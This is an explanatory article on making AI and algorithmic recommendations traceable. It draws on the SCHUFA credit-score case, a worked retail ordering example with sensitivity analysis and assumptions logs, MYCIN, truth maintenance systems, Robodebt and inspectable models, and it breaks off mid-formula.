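# Traceable AI recommendations: inspectable drivers, stated assumptions and audit trails

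## What does it mean for an AI recommendation to be traceable?

An AI recommendation is traceable when someone can link it to the data, model version, settings, assumptions and people behind it. Williams, Cloete and colleagues note in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that the term "traceability" comes from logistics, where it means following goods through their production. It came into use in artificial intelligence as software began to recommend loans, medical treatments, stock orders, job candidates and posts to read. A *recommendation* here is any output that proposes an action or ranks options, whether a person or another program acts on it.

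A refused loan in Germany, described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), illustrates how much people can ask about a single recommendation. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score, 85.96 according to Verfassungsblog (2023), and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its business partners made the decisions.

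OQ wanted to know which factors had counted against her. When she complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in 2018, the commissioner had to consider whether the model was sound, because German law allowed scoring only if the data were demonstrably relevant to the behaviour predicted, under a scientifically recognised statistical method. The commissioner found no established breach and rejected her complaint in 2020. An investigator reconstructing the refusal years later would ask which version of the score ran, on what data, and who had approved it. SCHUFA says that with the score it has since introduced, individuals and companies see the same figure for the first time, so the lender may have seen a different figure from the 85.96 that OQ received.

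A *driver* is a named factor that the system actually used and whose effect on the recommendation someone can state. In the new score, for example, a consumer with no payment disruptions, such as defaults or insolvency filings, receives 264 of a possible 999 points, according to PwC Legal. An *assumption* is something the recommendation depends on that the system's makers take as true, although the data at hand do not establish it. The CJEU described credit scoring in general as relying on the assumption that a person will behave as other people with comparable characteristics have behaved, but nothing in OQ's own file could establish that OQ would do so.

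### What "pattern matching" means

A *learned model* gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs by fitting to data, whereas in older software a programmer wrote the rule. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) describes machine learning as uncovering patterns in data and building mathematical models from them, which is useful where people would struggle to write specific rules. The usual shorthand for this is "pattern matching".

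Take n past borrowers. For each borrower i there is a list of inputs xᵢ (income, number of accounts, years at the same address) and an outcome yᵢ (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The developer chooses a family of formulas f(x; θ), where θ stands for a set of adjustable numbers, and a loss L that measures how far a prediction lies from the outcome. The computer then looks for the θ that makes the average loss as small as it can:

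(1/n) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

If f is a weighted sum of a dozen inputs, θ is little more than a dozen weights. In a large neural network, which passes the inputs through many layers of simple calculations, θ may contain billions of numbers. In both cases, the expression contains inputs, predictions and outcomes, but no term for *why* an input goes with an outcome. A pattern that exists for a good reason and one that is an accident of the data set lower the loss equally well.

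Kroll (2018) notes in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that a credit model could easily learn that the quality of a borrower's clothes correlates with income, and hence with creditworthiness. But nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant who hears of the rule can dress for it. Kroll argues that reviewers should reject such a model however strong the correlation. The patterns a model learns also depend on conditions staying roughly as they were when the data were collected. SCHUFA gives changed behaviour as a reason for replacing scores that dated from 2016. Small loans and the use of comparison sites had both become more common.

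A *black-box model* has inputs and outputs that people can see, but its workings are secret or too complex to follow. An *inspectable model* is one whose whole calculation a competent person can read and check. A model fitted to data can be inspectable, for example a scorecard with a dozen fitted weights.

### Four properties that come apart

An inspectable model, an explained output, a traceable output and a justified decision are different things, but discussions of AI often conflate them. Williams and colleagues found policy documents that use several terms for one idea, and they also discuss the opposite problem, where one term stands for several ideas.

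Inspectability is a property of the model. SCHUFA's new score is inspectable, at least as the company describes it, because it uses twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that consumers can add up themselves. The previous method used about 250 data points, by PwC Legal's count. But inspecting a model does not show whether a lender used it in a given case. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 percent of the companies that had used its six industry scores had switched to the new one, and SCHUFA expected about half of all customers to have done so by the end of 2026. A retailer that does not record which score it bought cannot trace its refusals, even if it bought the inspectable one.

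Suppose a bank scores applicants with a neural network. For every application, it logs the inputs, the exact model file, the settings, the output, the time, and the name of the manager who approved that version of the model. An investigator can rerun an applicant's case and get exactly the same score. The output is fully traceable, but nobody at the bank can explain why she scored lower than her neighbour.

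An explained output comes with an account of how it was produced. Often a second method generates that account afterward, and the account isn't guaranteed to be *faithful*, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output. Kroll warns of "just-so" stories that lend credence to a wrong idea. Wrong outputs come with explanations too, and people may believe them more readily because a machine supplied them. Even a faithful explanation doesn't identify the model version or the person who signed off on the output.

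Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, adopts a distinction from earlier work between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. Complaints about the new SCHUFA score show that people can have an explanation without accepting it as a justification. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, draws on cases from advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people could not find out why their score had fallen. Others knew which criterion had lowered it and objected to that criterion. One regularly compared prices and lost points for switching providers, and another asked what a flat had to do with finances. These cases are unusually striking, and vzbv warns that they don't indicate how common such complaints are. Moving home may also predict missed payments.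 A readable scorecard lets people argue about the criterion, but it cannot settle whether predictive power is a good enough reason to mark someone down for moving.

A decision may also be justified but untraceable. A lender that rejects an applicant with several unpaid court judgments may well be right, but may have kept no record that shows it. Worse, a trace may be complete but false. Brandes made 164 defective variants of three invented decision records and ran them through a format checker, which caught every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others. A well-formed record that misstates what happened would pass any check limited to the record itself.

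### Three accounts of what to keep

Definitions of traceability differ in how much they require. The European Commission's expert group on AI, quoted by Williams and colleagues, defines it as the capability to keep track of a system's data, development and deployment, typically through documented identification. An international standard for software engineering defines it as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. A technical report on configuration management goes further and requires each element to establish "its reason for existing". *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which collects the two engineering definitions, argues that they already go some way towards justification, but that nothing in the traced record determines whether the stated reason is good.

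Kroll's later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), defines traceability broadly. It requires establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. Kroll drew requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the available tools, and found gaps between what traceability requires and what practitioners have available. A 2020 talk by Kroll, in *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples of the evidence involved, including specifications, requirements and tests from development, inputs, outputs and logs from operation, and performance measures once the system is in use.

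In OQ's case, this would mean keeping the calculation behind her score, the data and choices SCHUFA used to build the scoring rule, and a statement of what the score was meant to predict. That statement is easy to leave out, but without it a reviewer can confirm that the software ran as designed and not notice that a lender was using it for a purpose its designers had not considered.

Recommendations often pass through several organisations. Singh, Cobbe and Norval's *decision provenance* would record the whole chain of inputs that leads to a decision and the effects that follow from it, naming the organisations along the way. It extends ordinary provenance, which records the origin of a piece of data and the steps it went through. In their example, sensor readings feed a predictive model, which writes its inferences to a database. Another process queries the database and passes the result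 to a second model, which triggers an action. Each component may belong to a different firm. A faulty sensor may cause damage far away and much later, with no visible link between the two.

OQ's case had a break of this sort. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard her appeal, observed that the lender could not have explained the score because it did not have the information. SCHUFA had the information but could say that it had decided nothing. The CJEU's answer, in vzbv's summary, was that a score is itself an automated decision if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract. One of the 2026 complaints involves a smaller break. A consumer disputed the age SCHUFA had recorded for a home address. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if the consumer supplied a registration certificate, which the consumer had to pay for, and, by the consumer's account, did not disclose where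 the figure had come from.

Decision provenance shows an auditor which data source, model or firm to examine next. It does not reveal how a model works, so the auditor still has to examine the model. Singh and colleagues also see a problem with incentives, because the records might establish the liability of the firms that would keep them.

*Reviewability*, proposed by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Lee and Jatinder Singh, is based on what a person would need to review a decision later. It borrows from English administrative law, under which courts examine how public bodies reach their decisions, and treats an automated decision as a process that begins well before anyone applies. Brandes lists the stages as commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For each stage, the organisation works out which records a reviewer would need, and the information should be relevant, accurate,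 proportionate and comprehensible in context. The records therefore cover the choice to buy or build a system at all, which a log of its outputs would miss. These criteria also count against indiscriminate logging, because millions of entries that no supervisor can understand are neither proportionate nor comprehensible. Cobbe, Lee and Singh left the format of the records to future guidance. Brandes proposes making a single record of each decision when it is issued, so that a reader doesn't have to piece together records from several stages.

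### Secrecy and complexity

OQ could not see what drove her score because SCHUFA would not show her. Disclosure can fix this kind of secrecy, and the twelve published criteria have removed much of it, although vzbv reports that people who asked about their own scores got only general answers. Disclosure helps less when the model is too complex to understand. A bank could publish every number in its neural network, and a rejected applicant still would not know the reason for the rejection.

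Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* argues that complex systems can still be understood and governed. Kroll thus rejects the premise of critics who conclude that important decisions should do without such systems altogether. Aircraft systems are also complex, yet their makers give robust guarantees of safety. Kroll reasons that somebody decided the system was fit for its purpose, and others can demand the grounds for that decision and test them. They can examine the design, asking what the requirements were, who set them, which alternatives the developers rejected and what tests the software passed. They can also examine the system's behaviour by measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll's example is an audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. Without needing to follow the internal calculation, the audit found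 that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll also holds that engineers can make any system's past outputs reproducible, even if the system uses randomness, and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice.

This argument is strong for the supervisor and the investigator but weaker for the applicant. A bank may have judged its model fit for use because of an accuracy figure. That figure is some reason to trust the model over thousands of loans, but it gives the applicant no information about her own. Kroll more or less accepts this. The paper denies that an individual right to explanation remedies opacity, and argues that policy should instead make known the assumptions, choices and judgements of adequacy behind a system. An assumptions log, which records each assumption and who approved it, is one way to do that. Kroll also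 grants that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, that audits are not guaranteed to uncover them, and that the people who need design records for review generally do not have access to them.

Kroll nonetheless calls inscrutability a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", by whoever controls the system. That seems right when a system is inscrutable because it is secret, but when the reason is complexity, whether the bank had a choice depends on what else it could have used. If a scorecard would have predicted defaults as well as the neural network, the bank didn't need to leave OQ's question unanswerable.

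## How can a recommendation be built from drivers and stated assumptions?

One way to make a recommendation traceable is to build it from named quantities that anyone can check. For example, a hypothetical shop must decide how many units of a product to order for next week. It usually sells 1,000 a week. Next week it will run a promotion, which the manager expects to add 20 percent to sales, and cut the price by 10 percent. To estimate the effect of the price cut, she needs the product's *price elasticity*, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1 percent. Nobody has measured it, so she assumes −1.5, which means the 10 percent cut adds 15 percent to sales. The shop already has 300 units in stock.

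| Driver | Effect in units | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weekly sales | | 1,000 |
| Promotion (+20%) | +200 | 1,200 |
| Price cut (+15%) | +180 | 1,380 |
| Stock on hand | −300 | 1,080 |

The system recommends ordering 1,080 units. Anyone who disagrees can point to the row they disagree with.

The split between the promotion and the price cut depends on which one the table applies first. If the price cut came first, it would add 150 units instead of 180, and the promotion would add 230 instead of 200. The difference is 30 units (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.15) that exist only because the shop does both, and the table counts them in whichever row comes later. The order is 1,080 either way. But a manager who asks how many sales the price cut brings in could be told 150 or 180, so the designer should choose a convention and write it down, or give the 30 units their own row.

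The rows also differ in reliability. The stock figure is a count, the 1,000 is an average of past weeks, and the 20 percent may come from one earlier promotion. The elasticity is a guess, but nothing in the multiplication distinguishes it from the other numbers.

### How much rests on each assumption

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing an input and recalculating to see how far the result moves. If the assumed elasticity is −0.5 instead, the price cut raises demand by only 5 percent, to 1,260 units, and the recommended order falls by 120 units to 960.

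The whole calculation fits in one line:

order = b(1 + p)(1 + e·c) − s

Here b is usual sales, p the promotion's effect, c the size of the price cut, e the elasticity without its minus sign, and s the stock. Raising e by 0.1 adds b(1 + p)c × 0.1, or 12 units. Raising p by one percentage point adds 11.5 units. These rates alone don't show which input deserves attention, because that also depends on how wrong each one could be. The manager therefore has to put a plausible range on every input:

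| Input | Plausible range | Resulting order | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weekly sales | 950 to 1,050 | 1,011 to 1,149 | 138 |
| Promotion effect | 16% to 24% | 1,034 to 1,126 | 92 |
| Elasticity | −0.5 to −2.0 | 960 to 1,140 | 180 |
| Stock on hand | 310 to 290 | 1,070 to 1,090 | 20 |

The elasticity has the widest spread, so if she can check only one input before ordering, she should check that. But the table changes one input at a time, and several could be wrong together. If usual sales, the promotion effect and the elasticity are all at the weak end of their ranges, the order should be 857, well below any order in the table.

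Sometimes it is useful to know the value of an assumption at which the decision changes. Suppose the supplier delivers free on orders of 1,000 or more, and the calculated order reaches 1,000 when the elasticity is about −0.83. The manager then only needs to judge whether customers respond more strongly than that, not whether the true figure is −1.5 or −1.2.

### Predictors and causes

Stock on hand is a driver of this recommendation because the calculation uses it, but it doesn't affect how many customers want the product. The price is assumed to affect that, and the 15 percent is a causal claim about how the price cut will affect sales. A *predictor* only has to carry information about the outcome, whether or not it causes it.

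Suppose the shop has only ever cut this price in December, when people are buying presents. In an ordinary week at full price, it sells 1,000 units. In a December week, it would sell 1,300 at full price, and the 10 percent price cut raises that by 15 percent to 1,495. The records contain only ordinary weeks at 1,000 and December weeks at 1,495. A model fitted to price alone will associate a 10 percent cut with 49.5 percent more sales, an elasticity of about −5.

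The model works very well as a forecast for next December, provided the shop cuts the price as usual. It predicts sales of 1,495, which is what the shop sells. It doesn't matter for this forecast that most of the increase comes from the season. But if the manager uses the model to decide whether to cut the price in March, it will again predict 1,495, and the shop will sell 1,150. Adding the promotion would raise the recommended order from 1,080 to 1,494.

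Statisticians write the forecast as E[sales | price], the average sales in weeks when the price was at a given level. The manager's decision in March depends on E[sales | do(price)], the average sales if someone sets the price at that level, whatever the season. The two can differ when something else, here the season, affects both price and sales. Adding the season to the model wouldn't help, because the shop cut the price in every December week and in no other week, and no fitting method can separate the effects of two things that always happened together. The manager could measure the effect of a price cut, instead of guessing it, by cutting the price in a few randomly chosen weeks and comparing them with the rest, though this would mean giving up some margin.

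The same distinction applies to credit scores that count a recent house move against people. While the correlation lasts, a lender can use it to forecast missed payments. But anyone who advises a borrower to stay put in order to become a safer risk is making a causal claim, which the correlation doesn't support.

### Writing the assumptions down

The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025) contains guidance for British civil servants on recording assumptions such as the −1.5. AQuA stands for analytical quality assurance. The first edition came out in 2015, after a review of the models government departments relied on, and a cross-government team rewrote it for 2025.

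The book defines an assumptions log as a register of assumptions that someone has assessed for risk and that a suitable group or stakeholder has signed off. Each entry should describe the assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record when, why and by whom it was made and who signed it off. The shop's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Price elasticity is −1.5 |
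| Effect | Order falls by 120 units if it is −0.5 |
| Reliability | Low: no price trial for this product |
| When made | 2 November |
| Why made | Typical figure for similar products |
| Made by | Pricing analyst |
| Signed off by | Head of buying |

In the book, "should" means "comply or explain", and "shall" marks a requirement that applies in all circumstances. The log's contents fall under "should", so a department can leave a field out if it gives a reason. Two related duties fall under "shall". All analysis shall have user documentation, even if the only user is the analyst, and the person who formally checks the work shall not be the person who did it.

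When analysts hand over their work, they may include logs that give the source, ownership and reliability of each assumption and details of any sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis is optional under that wording, but in practice analysts more or less have to do one to complete the log, since it's hard to quantify an assumption's effect without varying it. The book also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis without a review. A sunset date would suit the shop's elasticity, which may change as soon as a competitor opens nearby.

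According to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), the sections on black-box models are new in this edition. The requirements follow the life of a project:

- **Scoping.** The analyst and the official who commissioned the work should discuss ethics and risks, including whether a black-box model is appropriate for the problem at all.
- **Design.** The analyst should define the prediction, assess the data (including whatever data went into a model trained elsewhere), document why they chose the method, and plan to test the model on data it has not seen. They should also consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and decide what would trigger retraining.
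- **Analysis.** The team should carry out the planned checks and make sure that the automatic tests themselves work. They may also test performance in live use.
- **Sign-off.** The approver is responsible for confirming that the team has dealt with all risks and ethical considerations. This may involve an ethics committee, regular reviews and reports on the model's "health" as conditions change.

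None of these sections requires a statement of which inputs drove a particular output. The Government Analysis Function instead emphasises design, expert checks of the outputs and approval by a named person. This is close to Kroll's view that reviewers can govern a complex system without following its internal calculation. However, it can leave gaps in the log. If the shop bought a neural network that returned only the figure 1,380, the buyer would have no elasticity to record. The buyer could still record the assumption that next week will resemble the weeks in the training data, but not how many units depended on the response to price.

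### Programs that keep their own reasons

An assumptions log is a document that people keep beside a calculation. From the 1970s, researchers wrote programs that kept something similar inside it.

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, advised doctors on infections. Its medical judgement consisted of if-then rules that researchers had obtained from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a short one: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion if they definitely hold.

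The program worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude an identity, then checked whether their conditions held. Each condition became a new goal, which the program pursued through other rules or by asking the doctor. It recorded every goal, the rules it had tried and the reason each failed rule had failed in a *history tree*.

In the consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program explains that the answer will help determine the organism's category and displays the rule it is using. Three of the rule's conditions, including the stain and the shape, are already established, and only the hospital question is still open. A second WHY moves one level up the reasoning tree and shows that another rule uses the category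 to identify the organism. The command HOW moves down the tree to show how a conclusion was reached. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 27 with a certainty of 0.8. When the doctor asks the same about the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

These answers came from the rules MYCIN was running, which is a good reason to consider them faithful. MYCIN built its rules from a library of 60 components, each with a template for turning it into English, so it could translate a new rule without anyone writing an explanation for it. Its explanations of how it selected rules were weaker, because programmers had written that knowledge into the explanation code, which did not read the selection mechanism itself. A programmer who changed one without updating the other could have made the explanations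 wrong.

In the shop, HOW would lead from 1,080 to 1,380, then to the 15 percent, then to the −1.5, and finally to the manager who typed it in, where the trail ends. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's explanations, criticized the program for this same limit in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. MYCIN's rules linked findings to diagnoses but left out the deeper understanding of disease that supported those links. A doctor could therefore find out which rule the program had used, but not what justified it.

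### What to withdraw when an assumption fails

A program that records its reasons can also use them to determine what to withdraw when an input turns out to be wrong. Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system* of 1979 did this. According to *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986), the system labels each statement "in" if it currently accepts it and "out" if it does not. An "out" statement is not necessarily false, since the system may lack a reason to accept it.

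A statement is in if it has at least one valid justification. Each justification has two lists, and it is valid when every statement on the first list is in and every statement on the second is out. The second list lets the system believe something by default. For example, the shop's system could believe "elasticity is −1.5" as long as "there is evidence against −1.5" is out. In Doyle's system, an assumption is a belief that currently depends on another statement being out.

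Suppose a trial week shows that a price cut adds only 5 percent to sales. The statement "there is evidence against −1.5" comes in, so "elasticity is −1.5" goes out. The statements that the cut adds 15 percent, that demand is 1,380 and that the shop should order 1,080 also go out, if they have no other support. "Sales will be 1,200 before the price cut" stays in because it does not depend on the elasticity. If the system finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to their assumptions, picks one to reject and brings in a statement that defeats it.

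Johan de Kleer, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had been writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, predicts the measurements, and uses any conflict between the predictions and the actual measurements to narrow down which component has failed. It has to work with several incompatible assumptions at once. Doyle's system could hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time and had no efficient way to switch to another and back. The shop's manager would have the same trouble if she wanted to compare the orders for −1.5 and −0.5.

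De Kleer's solution was to attach to every conclusion a *label* that lists the sets of assumptions from which it follows. He calls each set an *environment*. If J stands for all the justifications recorded so far, a conclusion n holds in environment E when n follows logically from E and J together:

E, J ⊢ n

A label must have four properties. It is *consistent* if none of its environments leads to a contradiction; de Kleer calls an environment that does a *nogood*. It is *sound* if the conclusion follows from each environment, and *complete* if every consistent environment that supports the conclusion contains one of those listed. It is *minimal* if no listed environment contains another, so that none includes unneeded assumptions.

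For the shop, let B be the assumption that usual sales are 1,000 units and P the assumption that the promotion adds 20 percent. Let H be the assumption that the higher elasticity, −1.5, is correct, and L the assumption that the lower one, −0.5, is correct. The shop ran this promotion last year at full price and sold 1,200 units, so let Y be the assumption that next week will match that week, apart from the price cut. The planned price cut and the stock count are treated as facts. H and L cannot both be true, so {H, L} is a nogood.

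| Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|
| Sales of 1,200 before the price cut | {B, P}, {Y} |
| Price cut adds 15% | {H} |
| Price cut adds 5% | {L} |
| Order 1,080 | {B, P, H}, {Y, H} |
| Order 960 | {B, P, L}, {Y, L} |
| Order at least 960 | {B, P, H}, {Y, H}, {B, P, L}, {Y, L} |

To find the label for "order 1,080", the program takes one environment from the label of each statement the order depends on and merges them. It then discards any result that contains a nogood or is larger than necessary. A set such as {B, P, H, Y} would also support the order, but the program drops it because it contains {Y, H}.

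If someone disputes the 20 percent, the order of 1,080 in this table still stands, because last year's sales support it without P. But both environments for 1,080 contain H, the higher elasticity, so the order has no support without it. "Order at least 960" still has support if either elasticity is ruled out. If a trial rules out H, the program marks {H} as a nogood and deletes every environment that contains it. The label for 1,080 becomes empty, but "Order at least 960" is already in the table.

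Labels don't show how *much* depends on an assumption. H would appear in the same places if it were worth 2 units instead of 120, so the manager also needs sensitivity analysis. She needs the log too, because labels don't record who chose −1.5 or why. Labels can also require a lot of computation, since n assumptions have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a million for 20. Storing only minimal sets helps, and DeCoste (1991) notes that programs rarely need a full list of what is true under a given environment. Still, de Kleer recommended the method for problems where someone wants many of the possible answers, and warned that it involves extra work when one is enough.

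### Scorecards, decision tables and planning models

Companies use simpler versions of these ideas in credit scorecards. A scorecard like SCHUFA's divides each criterion into bands and assigns points to each band. The points often come from a *logistic regression*, which fits a weight for each band so that an applicant's weights add up to the logarithm of their odds of repaying. If the lender wants every 20 points to double the odds, it multiplies the weights by 20/ln 2, or about 28.9. An applicant with 40 more points than another then has four times the odds of repaying. The drivers are visible, but they are predictors of repayment, not necessarily causes. The lender must also set the cut-off between acceptance and refusal separately, based on how many losses it will tolerate.

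A decision table sets out rules in rows. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, gives such tables a common format, so that managers can read them and software can run the same version. The shop could use one to decide when a person must look at an order:

| Row | Calculated order | Elasticity tested this year? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
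| 1 | 500 or less | Either | Place the order |
| 2 | More than 500 | Yes | Place the order |
| 3 | More than 500 | No | Send to the buyer |

The order for 1,080 units falls under row 3. Each table has a *hit policy*, which determines what happens if several rows match. Under the "unique" policy, only one row may match any case, and software can check the table for overlaps and gaps before use. If the shop logs the row number and table version with each order, an investigator can find the rule that applied. DMN diagrams can also show the policy or expert behind a decision, so the shop can use them to explain why the limit is 500.

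Finance departments commonly use planning models with named drivers, often in spreadsheets. A budget may calculate revenue as customers × orders per customer × average price, with a named manager responsible for each figure. The shop's order calculation is a small model of this type. British officials share a definition of a model, quoted in guidance from the UK's energy department (DESNZ), that includes assumptions as well as calculations. Under that definition, changing the elasticity changes the model even if the formulas stay the same.

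*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes applying the same discipline to text drafted by a language model. The model drafts an argument for a decision as a network of claims. A separate program with fixed rules then rejects the draft unless every claim either links to approved evidence or is labelled "assumption", and a person must approve each assumption. This would stop a claim with no support from entering the record unnoticed, but it wouldn't stop a claim whose linked document fails to support it. Moghaddam acknowledges that a link to evidence doesn't guarantee correctness. The paper argues from the design and some worked examples and doesn't report a trial with real cases.

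### What a readable model can leave out

The labels for the shop's order listed as fact an assumption that the effects of the promotion and the price cut multiply. If the effects simply add, demand is 1,350 and the order is 1,050. The formula also makes the effect of a 10 percent price cut on sales exactly ten times that of a 1 percent cut. Economists often use a curve instead, on which sales are proportional to the price raised to the power of the elasticity. With the same elasticity of −1.5, the price cut increases sales by 17.1 percent and the order is 1,105. Neither choice appears in the log, although together they affect the order more than the stock count, which has a row in the sensitivity table.

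Other assumptions are harder to see in the arithmetic. The figure of 1,000 is what the shop sold, and customers wanted more than that if the shelf was sometimes empty. Ordering exactly the expected demand makes sense only if a leftover unit costs about as much as a missed sale, which is clearly not the case for fresh fish or Christmas cards. People can only log the assumptions they have noticed, and they are least likely to notice the ones they all share.

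Writing knowledge down is also slow, and some of it gets lost. Clancey recalls labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later he thought a more accurate title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." In a shop with 5,000 products, nobody will estimate and review 5,000 elasticities. The manager will probably use one figure for all snacks and another for all drinks, and each grouping is a new assumption. Learned models have an advantage here because they can fit thousands of separate patterns without anyone writing them out. How much accuracy the simpler model loses has to be measured case by case. The Government Analysis Function accepts that checking takes time too, and sees no need to spend months on a simple analysis that will have little influence on a decision.

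A number like 1,080 looks more exact than it is. If usual sales, the promotion effect and the elasticity can each fall anywhere in the ranges above, the right order could be anywhere from 857 to 1,262. MYCIN's 0.8 has the same weakness, because it looks like a measurement but expresses how strongly an expert believes something. The shop still has to order a single number, but the manager can show the range beside it. She also has to decide how many warnings to attach. The Government Actuary's Department article describes the aim as enough caveats to be honest but not so many that they confuse. It also reports that plain language increased precision, contrary to the writer's expectation.

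### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a simple, readable rule can do when its main assumption is wrong. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It ran from 2015 to 2019. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, so the scheme averaged them. In its simplest form, the rule divided a year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

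An invented student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefit. In the second half she earns nothing and claims benefit for 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150 (also an invented rule), the calculation reduces her entitlement by A$175 a fortnight and produces a debt of A$2,275 that she does not owe.

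The assumption was that people earn the same amount all year. An expert who reported to the later inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that this was unlikely to be true for many people without standard full-time hours. It was especially doubtful for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Payslips could have shown whether the assumption was true for any individual.

The assumption was also unlawful. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, quotes the inquiry's finding that the method was "in fact inconsistent with social security legislation". Sensitivity analysis on a sample of payslips would have shown how large the false debts were, but not that the government had no legal right to average. Identifying the legal problem required a lawyer's advice, and someone had to be willing to act on it.

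The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. According to LSJ's account of the report, the government had planned to apply the measure to more than 850,000 possible overpayments and collect over A$1 billion. Instead, it agreed in 2020 to refund more than A$720 million that people had already paid on about 430,000 debts. Cancelled and refunded debts totalled A$1.76 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

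An assumptions log would have required someone to write and sign the statement "earnings are the same every fortnight". That might have helped, because a reviewer could easily have questioned it. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that officials had pressed ahead despite knowing the scheme was unlawful, as The Independent reports, and a signature from one of them would not have protected anyone. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the commission's report, but the government continued to raise debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

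## How much accuracy does an inspectable model give up?

On tables of data like those lenders and hospitals keep, a well-built inspectable model usually loses a little accuracy, and sometimes none. The loss can be large on images, sound and free text. Its size depends largely on how far a learned model can find patterns that people would not have written down. Robodebt's designers relied on a rule that ignored how much many people's earnings vary through the year, a pattern that a model fitted to payslips would probably have picked up.

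### What a learned model can find

People who write rules by hand often miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one among patients with pneumonia. The risk of dying rises with age in patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. A formula with one weight for age and one for cancer cannot express this.

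Rule writers also leave out weak signals. A lender might have a hundred unrelated yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant, each raising or lowering the logarithm of the odds of default by 0.1. One fact changes the odds by only about 10 percent, so nobody would bother to put it on a scorecard. But the spread of a sum of independent effects grows with the square root of their number, so all hundred together typically shift the total by 0.1 × √100 = 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7. A scorecard with room for only ten of them captures a typical shift of 0.32, or a factor of 1.4.

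### Why training leaves the drivers undetermined

The inputs in real tables overlap, and this makes it hard to say which of them drives a prediction. A lender might hold two income figures for each borrower, one from tax returns and one from payslips, which agreed for everyone in its records. If the best score gives income a total weight of 3, these three formulas fit the past equally well:

- 3 × tax figure
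- 3 × payslip figure
- 1.5 × tax figure + 1.5 × payslip figure

How training splits the weight between the two figures depends on details such as the starting values or the order of the columns. This matters for an applicant who lost her job last month. If her tax figure is 1 and her payslip figure is 0, she scores 3 with all the weight on the tax figure, 0 with all of it on the payslip figure, and 1.5 with an even split. The developer can force the even split by penalising the squares of the weights, but should record that assumption in the log.

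A neural network has far more freedom of this kind, because it can build nearly the same predictions from many combinations of inputs. Readable models have the problem too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that small changes in the training data can produce a completely different decision tree, and that overlapping inputs can have the same effect on linear models. Anyone who reads the lender's formula can see which income figure it uses, but not that another formula would have done just as well.

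### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

Rounding the weights of a logistic regression into scorecard points tends to cost accuracy, according to Rudin. RiskSLIM, a program by Berk Ustun and Rudin, searches for whole-number points directly. It looks for the points bⱼ, each between −10 and 10, that minimise

(1/n) · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ · Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ · (number of non-zero points)

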